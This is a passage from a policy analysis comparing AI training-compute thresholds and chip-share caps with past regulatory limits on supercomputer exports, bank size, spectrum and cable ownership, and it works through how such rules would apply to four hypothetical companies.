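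From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The later rows of the table show the limits for a group that included China, India and Russia.

| In force from | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| Later in 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
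| October 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributed the October 2000 increase to "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". Over the decade the limit roughly doubled each year, but most of the increase came at the end. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 civilian limit would have applied to many ordinary office machines.

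Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several computers together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Staff at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said such clusters were harder to run than to build, because people had to do much of the scheduling by hand. The limit therefore still caused some inconvenience. A threshold on training compute doesn't have this weakness, since it counts every operation used to train a model, however many machines are involved.

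In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO called the decision to raise the limit to 190,000 MTOPS "analytically weak". The law required the president to tell Congress which computers foreign suppliers could offer, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. In December 2001 the administration predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 processors and a speed of nearly 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys made one. The Commerce Department hadn't formally studied what foreign companies could supply. It had relied on information from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

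The administration also said little about how the computers could help a foreign military. A 2001 report by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the new limit on the market and on what they thought the government could control, not on the computers' military uses. The State Department conceded that the justification had gaps, but said clusters had made such computers impossible to control effectively.

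Officials raised the limit because they thought they could no longer enforce the old one and because American companies wanted to sell the computers. The computers were still as useful for designing weapons after they became common. Officials may likewise fail to keep a FLOP threshold in line with risk.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced MTOPS. The old measure included operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips had become very good at, and so overstated their scientific power by up to a factor of two. The new one counted only 64-bit arithmetic. It also gave a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 to other processors. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which allowed:

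0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83 trillion operations per second for vector processors
0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 trillion for other processors

GAO couldn't establish why officials had chosen the 0.75 threshold, because the officials hadn't documented their steps. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the change removed the licence requirement for 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002. Officials had also relied on the Top500 list of supercomputers, which uses self-reported figures. The Commerce Department answered that agencies had compared the list with military test results, but it gave GAO no record of how many computers they had checked.

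The new measure also went out of date. The president reported an increase in its limit to Congress in 2011, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* raised the limit again in 2016. The measure was also a poor one for AI, because developers train models mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Total processing performance, the score in today's chip rules, counts the kind of short operations that officials stopped counting in 2006.

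The MTOPS limit on computers took ten years to rise almost a thousandfold. The training compute of the largest models would grow by the same factor in about four and a half years if it kept growing 4.6-fold a year. To keep up with these models, a FLOP threshold would have to rise about twice as fast as the MTOPS limit did.

### Large banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, required stricter supervision of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Companies could grow past that size, but they then had to meet additional requirements, such as holding more cash in reserve and planning for their own orderly failure.

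In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply some of the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Adjusting for the roughly 15% rise in consumer prices since 2010 would have raised the threshold only to about $58 billion. Supporters argued that the old threshold had covered regional banks whose failure wouldn't endanger the financial system.

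Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, more than four times the old threshold but less than the new one. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve concluded that the lighter approach it had adopted after the 2018 law had made supervision less effective. It also blamed the bank's managers, and nobody can be sure that stricter rules would have saved the bank. But the case shows that legislators trying to fix a threshold that covers too many companies can raise it too far.

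In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule that indexes several of its smaller thresholds to consumer prices. Only Congress can index the $250 billion threshold, because it is set by statute. Indexing stops inflation from lowering a threshold in real terms, but it wouldn't have helped Congress decide whether a bank with $200 billion in assets is dangerous.

The corresponding mistake with FLOP thresholds would be to raise the number tenfold because too many harmless models had passed it, which would also exempt some dangerous ones. The AI Act reduces this risk somewhat by letting the European Commission apply the same rules to individual models below the threshold.

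### Radio spectrum

Mobile operators carry calls and data over radio frequencies, known as spectrum, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses. In 1994 the FCC limited each operator to 45 MHz of spectrum in any one area. The limit was a fixed number, but it amounted to 25% of the about 180 MHz then available for mobile service.

The FCC raised the limit to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere in 2001, and let it expire at the start of 2003. From 2004 it used a share-based "screen" instead. If a merger or purchase would give an operator more than about one-third of the suitable spectrum in an area, the FCC looks more closely at the effect on competition there, but it can still approve the deal.

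The number behind the one-third grew as the FCC opened new frequency bands and decided that they were suitable for mobile service:

| Year | Spectrum counted | Limit or screen | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 180 MHz | 45 MHz | 25% |
| 2004 | About 200 MHz | 70 MHz | 35% |
| 2007 | 280 MHz | 95 MHz | 34% |
| 2014 | 580.5 MHz | 194 MHz | 33% |

If the FCC had kept the 45 MHz limit, no operator could have held even 8% of the spectrum counted in 2014, and it would have taken at least 13 operators to use all of it. Networks are expensive to build, so few areas could have supported that many.

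The FCC has two advantages that a regulator of AI compute would lack. It issues the licences, so it knows how much spectrum exists and who holds it. New bands also become available every few years, after a public decision, while new chips arrive every week.

Even so, the FCC has to decide which bands to count, and its choice affects operators differently. Suppose an operator holds 100 MHz of the 300 MHz counted in an area, or 33%. If the FCC adds a 150 MHz band that belongs to others, the operator's share falls to 22%, though its holdings haven't changed. If the operator holds the whole new band, its share rises to 56%. A regulator of AI compute would face similar arguments over whether to count older chips or chips that a company uses only to choose advertisements.

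Total spectrum holdings also don't reflect differences in quality. Low frequencies travel farther and pass through walls more easily, so since 2014 the FCC has paid special attention to deals that would give one operator a large share of the spectrum below 1 GHz. A regulator of AI compute could similarly assess a company's share of the newest chips separately from its share of all chips.

### Cable subscribers

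In 1992 Congress told the FCC to limit the size of cable companies because it worried that a very large one could stop a new television channel from reaching enough viewers to survive. In 1993 the FCC set the limit at 30% of subscribers. The Department of Justice's brief in *Consumer Fedn. Am. v. FCC* quotes a version of the rule that measured a company's share against all multichannel television subscribers in the country, including satellite customers. That version also counted the subscribers of any provider in which the company had an "attributable interest", so a company couldn't avoid the cap by owning parts of several others.

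The cap restricted very few companies. In March 2001 only AT&T was above it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001), while AOL Time Warner served about 13% of the market.

The FCC calculated the percentage from the needs of a new channel. In 1999 it estimated that a channel needed 15 million subscribers, which it rounded up to 20% of the roughly 80 million who existed. A typical channel reached only half of the subscribers of the companies that carried it, so those companies had to serve:

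0.20 / 0.50 = 40% of the market

The FCC wanted a channel to survive even if the two largest companies both refused to carry it. The channel needed 40% of the market, so the FCC divided the other 60% between those two companies, limiting each to 30%. If the FCC had planned for only one company refusing, it could have let that company have the full 60%.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected this reasoning in 2001. The FCC had no evidence that cable companies were colluding against channels. If two companies independently turned down the same channel, they were making legitimate editorial choices, which the statute didn't forbid. The court had upheld the statute in 2000, but the FCC also had to justify the number it chose because a cap restricts cable companies' speech. It needed "a record that validates the regulations", Judge Stephen Williams wrote, as quoted in NextTV's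 *Judges lift cable ownership cap*.

The FCC tried again in 2008 and arrived at the same 30%. This time it assumed that only one company would refuse a channel, which under the old estimates would have given a cap of 60%. But it now thought that a channel needed 19.03 million of about 96 million subscribers, and that it would reach only 27.42% of those served by the companies that carried it:

(19.03 / 96) / 0.2742 = 72%

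The FCC estimated that a channel needed to be carried by companies serving 70% of the market, which left 30% for the largest company. This cap was lower than the earlier 60% almost entirely because the FCC now estimated that a channel would reach a smaller share of those companies' subscribers. At the earlier estimate of 50%, a channel would have needed companies serving only 40% of the market, and the cap would again have been 60%. The court found the lower estimate "somewhat surprising", since cable systems had many more channels to fill than in 1999.

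Comcast, which had about 25% of subscribers, sued, and the court struck down the cap for good in August 2009 (Yao, 2009, *Court rejects cap on cable market share*). In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), Judge Ginsburg explained that the FCC had again failed to take proper account of satellite television, although the court had told it to in 2001. Satellite companies' share of subscribers had grown from 18% to 33% in six years. Almost half of their customers had switched from cable, and other viewers could do the same if their cable company refused a popular channel.

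The FCC had counted satellite customers in its total of subscribers but not in its other two estimates. It argued that the effect of competition on a channel's chances was hard to measure. The court replied that this difficulty might justify simplifying assumptions, but not ignoring an obviously relevant factor. The court cancelled the rule instead of giving the FCC a third attempt, partly because antitrust law would still protect competition.

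The number of subscribers the cap allowed a company had grown with the market, from 24 million out of 80 million to 28.8 million out of 96 million. But satellite television had given channels another way to reach viewers, so a company with 30% of subscribers had less power over channels than before, which weakened the reason for the cap.

A 20% cap on AI compute could age in the same way. If better algorithms let small companies match the leaders with few chips, a company with 20% of the chips would have less of an advantage, and the cap might be too strict. If that share came to give a company more power, the cap might be too lenient. An agency setting the cap would need to keep up-to-date evidence of how much power a given share confers. The FCC failed twice to justify its cap, even though it had detailed data on subscribers and channels.

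### Acquisitions and growth

Congress set the percentages for banks itself. Courts can't overturn a statute merely because its number looks arbitrary, as they can with an agency's rule, although they can still find it unconstitutional. This is one reason the bank limits have lasted longer than the cable cap.

Under the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, the Federal Reserve generally can't approve a bank's purchase of a bank in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10% of all insured deposits in the United States. The FDIC calculates and publishes that total, using reports that every insured bank has to file. The limit has affected large deals. When Bank of America bought FleetBoston in 2004, the combined company held just under 10%.

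The Dodd-Frank Act added a similar limit on liabilities, because some large financial companies rely more on borrowing from investors than on deposits. A financial company can't merge with or buy another if the result would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. The Federal Reserve publishes this total by 1 July each year. It is an average of the totals at the ends of the two previous years, and it applies for the next twelve months. For most banks, the Federal Reserve calculates liabilities from assets weighted by risk, so safe government bonds add little to a bank's share.

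Both limits restrict acquisitions but not internal growth. A bank with 9% of the country's deposits can't buy a bank with 2%, because the result would be 11%. But if it reaches 11% by attracting new customers, it breaks no rule. It then can't make further acquisitions that the limits cover.

The cable cap was different because it limited how many customers a company could serve, no matter how it had gained them. A company at 30% would have had to turn new customers away unless the total number of customers in the market grew. Comcast complained in court that the cap limited both its purchases of other companies and its opportunity "to grow internally".

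A limit on acquisitions is easier to obey and enforce than a cap on share itself. The regulator needs to know a company's share only when the company proposes a deal, and it can enforce the limit by refusing permission. No company has to sell anything because a rival shrank or the regulator corrected its statistics. A bank whose share rose from 9.9% to 10.1% because other banks lost deposits would face no penalty. Limiting only acquisitions avoids the worst practical problems with capping a company's share of AI compute, and it answers much of the objection that a cap punishes success.

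A 10% cap on holdings would guarantee at least ten banks, but a 10% limit on acquisitions doesn't prevent one bank from reaching 50% by attracting depositors. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of deposits when it bought the failed First Republic Bank in May 2023. The purchase was legal because the limits exempt failing banks, since a quick sale can stop a panic from spreading. The exemption also let the largest bank grow through a purchase when its rivals were weakest.

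### Indexed lines

US merger law has used a dollar threshold both with and without an index. Companies have to report large mergers to the government before completing them. Congress set the basic reporting threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for almost 25 years, while consumer prices roughly tripled. It then raised the threshold to $50 million, little more than enough to catch up with inflation, and tied it to the size of the economy from 2005. Routine annual adjustments had brought it to $126.4 million by 2025.

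The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users, about 10% of the EU's population. If the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission has to adjust the threshold so that it again equals 10%. Population figures are reliable and change slowly, and the threshold has stayed at 45 million. Counting users is harder. The online shop Zalando argued before the EU's General Court that the Commission had counted too many of its customers, but the court ruled against it in September 2025.

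### Applying these limits to AI compute

Share limits in banking and spectrum are calculated from data that officials already collect for other purposes from companies they already regulate. The 10% limit on deposits uses insured deposits in the United States, so no foreign bank can distort the total by refusing to report. An AI regulator could similarly limit each company's share of the AI chips in the regulator's country. But a company could then keep its share down by building data centres abroad, if another country would host them.

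The bank limits also work with old figures because the totals change slowly. If financial liabilities grow by 3% a year, the Federal Reserve's two-year average makes the 10% limit equal to about 9.7% of the current total when the figure takes effect, and 9.4% when it expires a year later. At the recent 2.6-fold yearly growth, a world compute stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of one year would have been 7.7 million a year earlier. The same method with a 20% limit would give:

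0.2 × (7.7 million + 20 million) / 2 = 2.8 million

By the following July, when the figure took effect, the stock of AI chips would be about 32 million, so the limit would actually be 8.6% of the stock. A year later it would be 3.3%. The US merger threshold took about two decades to grow as much as the stock of AI chips grows in a year.

The distinction between acquisitions and internal growth is harder to apply to AI companies. A bank grows internally when people deposit money with it, while an AI company usually grows by buying chips from a supplier. Lawmakers would have to decide whether buying new chips counts as an acquisition. If it does, the limit becomes an ordinary cap on growth. If only purchases of other companies and their data centres count, the limit resembles the bank rules and is much easier to enforce. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat long rental contracts,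 since renting a rival's entire data centre can add as much computing power as buying it.

A limit on purchases of existing chips would have little effect while the stock of chips grows this fast, because newer chips would soon make up most of the stock. A company could reach a very large share of it just by ordering more new chips than its rivals.

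## What each rule would do to the same group of companies

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. Company A holds 5 million of them, B holds 3.6 million, C holds 2.4 million and D holds 200,000, while many small owners hold the other 8.8 million. The companies and figures are invented. A rents most of its chips to customers and uses the rest to choose advertisements and train medium-sized models. B, C and D compete to build the most capable models. The small owners train nothing above 10^25 FLOP.

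The table compares a trigger at 10^26 FLOP, a frontier-connected threshold at one-tenth of the largest model, and a 20% share cap.

| Company | Share of the stock | Largest training run (FLOP) | 10^26 trigger | Frontier-connected threshold | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 4 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Over the cap |
| B | 18% | 2 × 10^27 | Duties | Duties | Under the cap |
| C | 12% | 3 × 10^26 | Duties | Duties | Under the cap |
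| D | 1% | Just over 10^26 | Duties | No duties | Under the cap |

### The fixed trigger

D reaches the trigger by using 29,000 of its chips, or 0.15% of the world's stock, for one 100-day training run at the same useful speed as in earlier examples. A has 25 times as many chips as D but no duties, because its largest run is well under 10^26 FLOP. If A took back the chips it rents out, it could train more than 400 models of that size at once and still have no duties.

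The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would apply to all four companies. But if A stopped training models and only rented out chips, no training threshold, however low, would apply to it. Renting D the 29,000 chips would not give A a provider's duties either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the provider as the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name.

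A's advertising models might be exempt at any size, because the Commission doesn't count a model as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 to carry out the US executive order was worded more broadly, applying to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations.

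That proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would also have required A to report its very large computing clusters, under a separate duty in the order. The government would have known where A's largest clusters were, but A could have kept building them.

### Selling, scrapping or waiting

A has 5 million chips, and 20% of the world's stock is 4 million. If A sells 1 million chips, the buyers keep using them, so the world's stock stays at 20 million and A's share is exactly 20%. If A scraps 1 million instead, the world's stock falls to 19 million, and A's remaining 4 million are still 21.1% of it. To comply, A has to scrap x million chips, where:

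(5 − x) / (20 − x) = 0.2, and therefore x = 1.25

If A scraps 1.25 million chips, it will have 3.75 million of the world's 18.75 million, or 20%. That many H100s would have cost $31 billion to $40 billion new at Epoch AI's estimated 2024 prices, so A would almost certainly prefer to sell them. Scrapping them would also raise B's share from 18% to 19.2%, even though B had bought nothing.

The effect of a sale depends on who buys the chips. B can buy only 400,000 before it reaches the cap, but C can buy all of them. If C did, A, B and C together would still hold 55% of the stock. If the small owners bought the chips instead, the three companies' combined share would fall to 50%.

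A could also comply by pausing its chip purchases. Its 5 million chips would be 20% of the stock once everyone else's holdings had grown from 15 million to 20 million. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, this would take less than four months. A short grace period could therefore spare A from selling or scrapping any chips.

Suppose A sells the million chips and everyone else's stock then doubles from 16 million to 32 million. The cap allows A to double its own stock to 8 million, which brings the world total to 40 million. Everyone else still has four times as many chips as A, as the argument from relative power requires. But A can now do twice as much computation as before, and the cap doesn't prevent another doubling.

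The cap also does little to limit the size of A's models. With 5 million chips, A could perform 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, and with 4 million it would need 125 days. Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would forbid both that run and B's existing model, but it would let A keep all its chips.

### The threshold that follows the largest model

B's model took 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of the largest model is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. New models the size of B's and C's current ones would be above it, and one like D's would be below it. D's model is no safer than it was under the fixed trigger, but a new one like it would be exempt because B has trained a model 20 times larger.

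The chosen distance from the frontier determines which of B's rivals have duties. At half an order of magnitude, the threshold is 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP and applies only to B. At one and a half orders, it is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP and applies to B, C and D. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 6 to 8 new models a year for the shorter distance and 20 to 24 for the longer one. For one order of magnitude, their 90% intervals run from 6 to 35 models a year, so a regulator couldn't count on a steady workload.

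B could free C's next model from duties by training a model with 10^28 FLOP, but this would take 2.9 million chips, or 80% of B's stock, for 100 days. B might also be slightly less willing to do this because it would spare a competitor paperwork.

Company A has no duties under either kind of training threshold, though it owns a quarter of the world's AI chips. A regulator who wanted to watch both Company A and Company D would need one rule about models and another about chip holdings.

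### Compliance costs

Critics of regulation often argue that it favours large companies because they can spread its costs over more business. Suppose that tests and reports cost $5 million for each model. At $2 an hour for an H100, D's training run costs $139 million and B's costs $2.8 billion, so the tests and reports would add 3.6% to D's costs but only 0.18% to B's. The frontier-connected threshold would favour D, the smaller developer, because D would pay nothing under it.

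Heim and Koessler expect the burden on smaller developers to grow as computing gets cheaper. In three years, D's run might cost $63 million, and the same tests would add 8% to that cost. Kumar and Manning say companies might also avoid releasing models that come with extra duties.

Under the US proposal, a company that had filed one report would have had to keep reporting every quarter while it met the conditions, and then report in each of the next seven quarters that nothing had changed. If D had trained one large model and then stopped, it would have been filing for almost two more years.

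But D is small only compared with the other three. Its 200,000 chips would rent for about $3.5 billion a year at $2 an hour, so a $5 million cost wouldn't drive it out of business. That cost would matter more to a start-up that rented 29,000 chips for a single run. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending test would protect such companies and reduce the pressure towards concentration. These arguments are based on how fixed costs usually work, not on measurements of how compute thresholds have affected small developers.

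A share cap distributes the burden differently. Nearly all of it falls on A, which has to give up chips or business. B, at 18%, has to track its own purchases and everyone else's. D needs to do little more than report what it owns.

### A weaker leader and a closer race

A company that is far ahead can delay a model to fix a safety problem without losing its lead. Companies that are nearly level have less time for such delays. Some people therefore worry that a cap would weaken the leader and make the race more dangerous.

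A has the most chips, but B has the largest model. The cap would reduce A's advantage over B in chips from 1.4 times to 1.1 times, which would have little effect on competition between frontier models because A isn't training one. A's sale of chips to meet the cap could matter more. If C bought the million chips, B's advantage over C would shrink from 1.5 times to less than 1.1 times. C could then train frontier models on chips that A had used to select advertisements or serve cloud customers.

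C didn't need those chips to catch up, though. A run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP takes about 580,000 chips for 100 days, and C already had four times that number. If C increased the size of its training runs 4.6-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's forecast, it would match B's current model in about 15 months. How quickly C catches up depends mostly on how many of its chips it is willing to use for one model, and a cap doesn't affect that decision.

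The closest thing to evidence is the figures in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Among notable models, the largest accounted for 46% of the year's total training compute in 2020 and about 10% in 2024. That total would have let at most two developers train a model of that size in 2020, and about ten in 2024. The frontier seems to have become more crowded without a cap, although the 2024 data were probably incomplete. The figures don't show whether crowding made developers less careful.

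A trigger should affect the race less. D could stop its training run after 99 days, finish with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and have no duties. It would lose about 1% of its training, which would hardly change its position in the race. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep models just below thresholds in this way, and warn that regulators might respond with burdensome audits.

### Whether rivals would build more

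A cap might also encourage A's rivals to expand. If A can't respond to a large purchase by B or C, either of them can expect to win more customers with the same investment. A would benefit from their expansion too, because it would be allowed to add one chip for every four that the others add.

The cap's effect on the world total depends on what limits the supply of chips. Suppose factories can make 10 million chips next year and customers want all of them. Without a cap, A might buy a quarter, or 2.5 million. If A starts the year at exactly 20%, the cap lets it buy 2 million, and the others buy 8 million. The world still gets 10 million more chips, so the cap changes who owns them but doesn't slow AI development.

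If chips were plentiful, the loss of A's orders could reduce the total, unless lower prices led others to buy more. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress and redistributing AI development as separate uses of compute policy, and a share cap is designed for redistribution. No government has imposed such a cap, so how much rivals would build in response is still open to argument.

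### A cap in one country

Suppose that A and B are in a country that adopts the cap, while C is in one that doesn't. A sells its million chips to small owners, and C then buys another 10 million, for a total of 12.4 million. The other owners, including C, now have 26 million chips in total, so A may hold 6.5 million. If A bought its full allowance, C would still have almost twice as many chips as A and 38% of the world's stock, so the cap would have moved the largest concentration of computing power abroad.

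A government worried about foreign rivals would be reluctant to accept this. The US proposal of 2024 was partly meant to help officials decide whether they needed to encourage the development of powerful models, because the armed forces and their suppliers wanted to use them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on computing power give companies and countries a reason to evade those controls or build separate supply chains.

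A trigger can reach foreign companies more easily if it applies to what they sell. The AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so C would have to comply if it wanted European customers. If C supplied a model to another company outside the EU, it could avoid the duties by clearly ruling out European use. A company that then built the model into a product for Europe would become the provider.

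The US proposal instead covered American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. It might not have covered C if C operated entirely abroad. A country with a share cap could refuse to let C sell there until it complied, but officials would then have to count C's chips in another country.

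### What counts as one training run

Suppose D trains its model for 50 days, saves it, and later starts a second run from the saved version. Each run takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A law that applies to single runs above 10^26 FLOP might miss both, so it has to specify when a second run counts as a continuation of the first.

The European Commission avoids this problem by counting all of a model's development, starting with the large pre-training run. It treats anything the provider does to the model afterwards as part of the same model, so D's two runs would add up to just over 10^26 FLOP. D also couldn't stay under the threshold by training several smaller models and averaging their weights, because the Commission adds the compute used for all of them.

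The Commission's guidelines also answer several questions about what belongs in the total:

| Computation | Does it count towards the European threshold? |
|---|---|
| Generating training data that isn't public | Yes, including data the developer throws away |
| Generating training data that is public | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
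| Training the larger model that a smaller one imitates | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. But suppose B trains a small copy of its largest model with 3% of the original's compute, the ratio that DistilBERT achieved. The copy takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and B doesn't have to add the 2 × 10^27 FLOP used to train the original. The copy would be above the European threshold but below a 10^26 threshold that counted compute the same way.

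It is unclear whether computation lost to a fault counts toward a threshold. Suppose D plans a 95-day run, but a fault destroys ten days of work and D has to repeat them. The 95 useful days come to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and all 105 days come to 1.05 × 10^26. The Commission's list doesn't mention restarts. Its general rule is to count computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving out the ten lost days, but a regulator with a 10^26 trigger would have to decide whether to count them.

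The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the reported one. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold.

The law must also cover cases where someone else continues the training. Suppose C publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and D modifies it using another 5 × 10^25. Under the Commission's one-third rule, D doesn't become the provider, because it has used less than 10^26 FLOP, one-third of C's compute. If C keeps its training compute secret and D can't estimate it, the limit drops to one-third of the general threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same modification would make D the provider. If several organisations train a model together, the coordinator usually counts as the provider, but the Commission decides case by case.

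### Who counts as the holder of a chip

A cap on holdings needs equally detailed rules about ownership. Company A could move a million chips to a subsidiary and claim to hold only 4 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other legal methods that could prevent this, besides the tests for common control in banking law. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and labour law can treat closely connected businesses as a single employer. Bankruptcy courts can combine the assets and debts of related companies.

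These methods are most useful when one company clearly controls another. They help less with a joint venture between independent companies. Suppose that A puts a million chips into a venture that it owns equally with C:

| How the regulator counts the venture's chips | A's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|
| Towards neither company | 20% | 12% |
| Half towards each | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| In full towards both | 25% | 17% |

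A would comply only if the regulator ignored the venture. Counting the chips in full towards both companies is the hardest method to evade, but it makes the shares add up to more than 100%. It also treats a company with little influence over a venture the same as one that runs it.

A smaller stake raises the same problem. If A owned a tenth of C, and the law counted all of C's chips towards A, A's total would be 7.4 million, or 37% of the world's stock. If the law ignored stakes below a quarter, A could buy just under a quarter of each of several rivals. Lawmakers therefore have to set a percentage for ownership as well as for chips, and consider other kinds of influence, such as the right to appoint directors.

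Leases can change which company breaks the cap. Suppose A rents a million chips to B for five years. If the law counts chips by owner, A has 25% and B has 18%. If it counts them by user, A has 20% and B has 23%, so B breaks the cap instead of A. If each chip counts towards both its owner and its main user, both companies break it.

The US proposal covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company that rents an entire data centre for five years might fit that description, while one that rents a few thousand chips by the hour probably wouldn't. A market-share cap would need a minimum length and size for the leases it counts, and companies would write contracts that fell just short of those minimums.

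A could even sell a million chips to a bank and immediately rent them back. The bank would own 5% of the world's chips without running any models, and A would still be using 5 million chips. A would still fully comply with a cap that counted only ownership.
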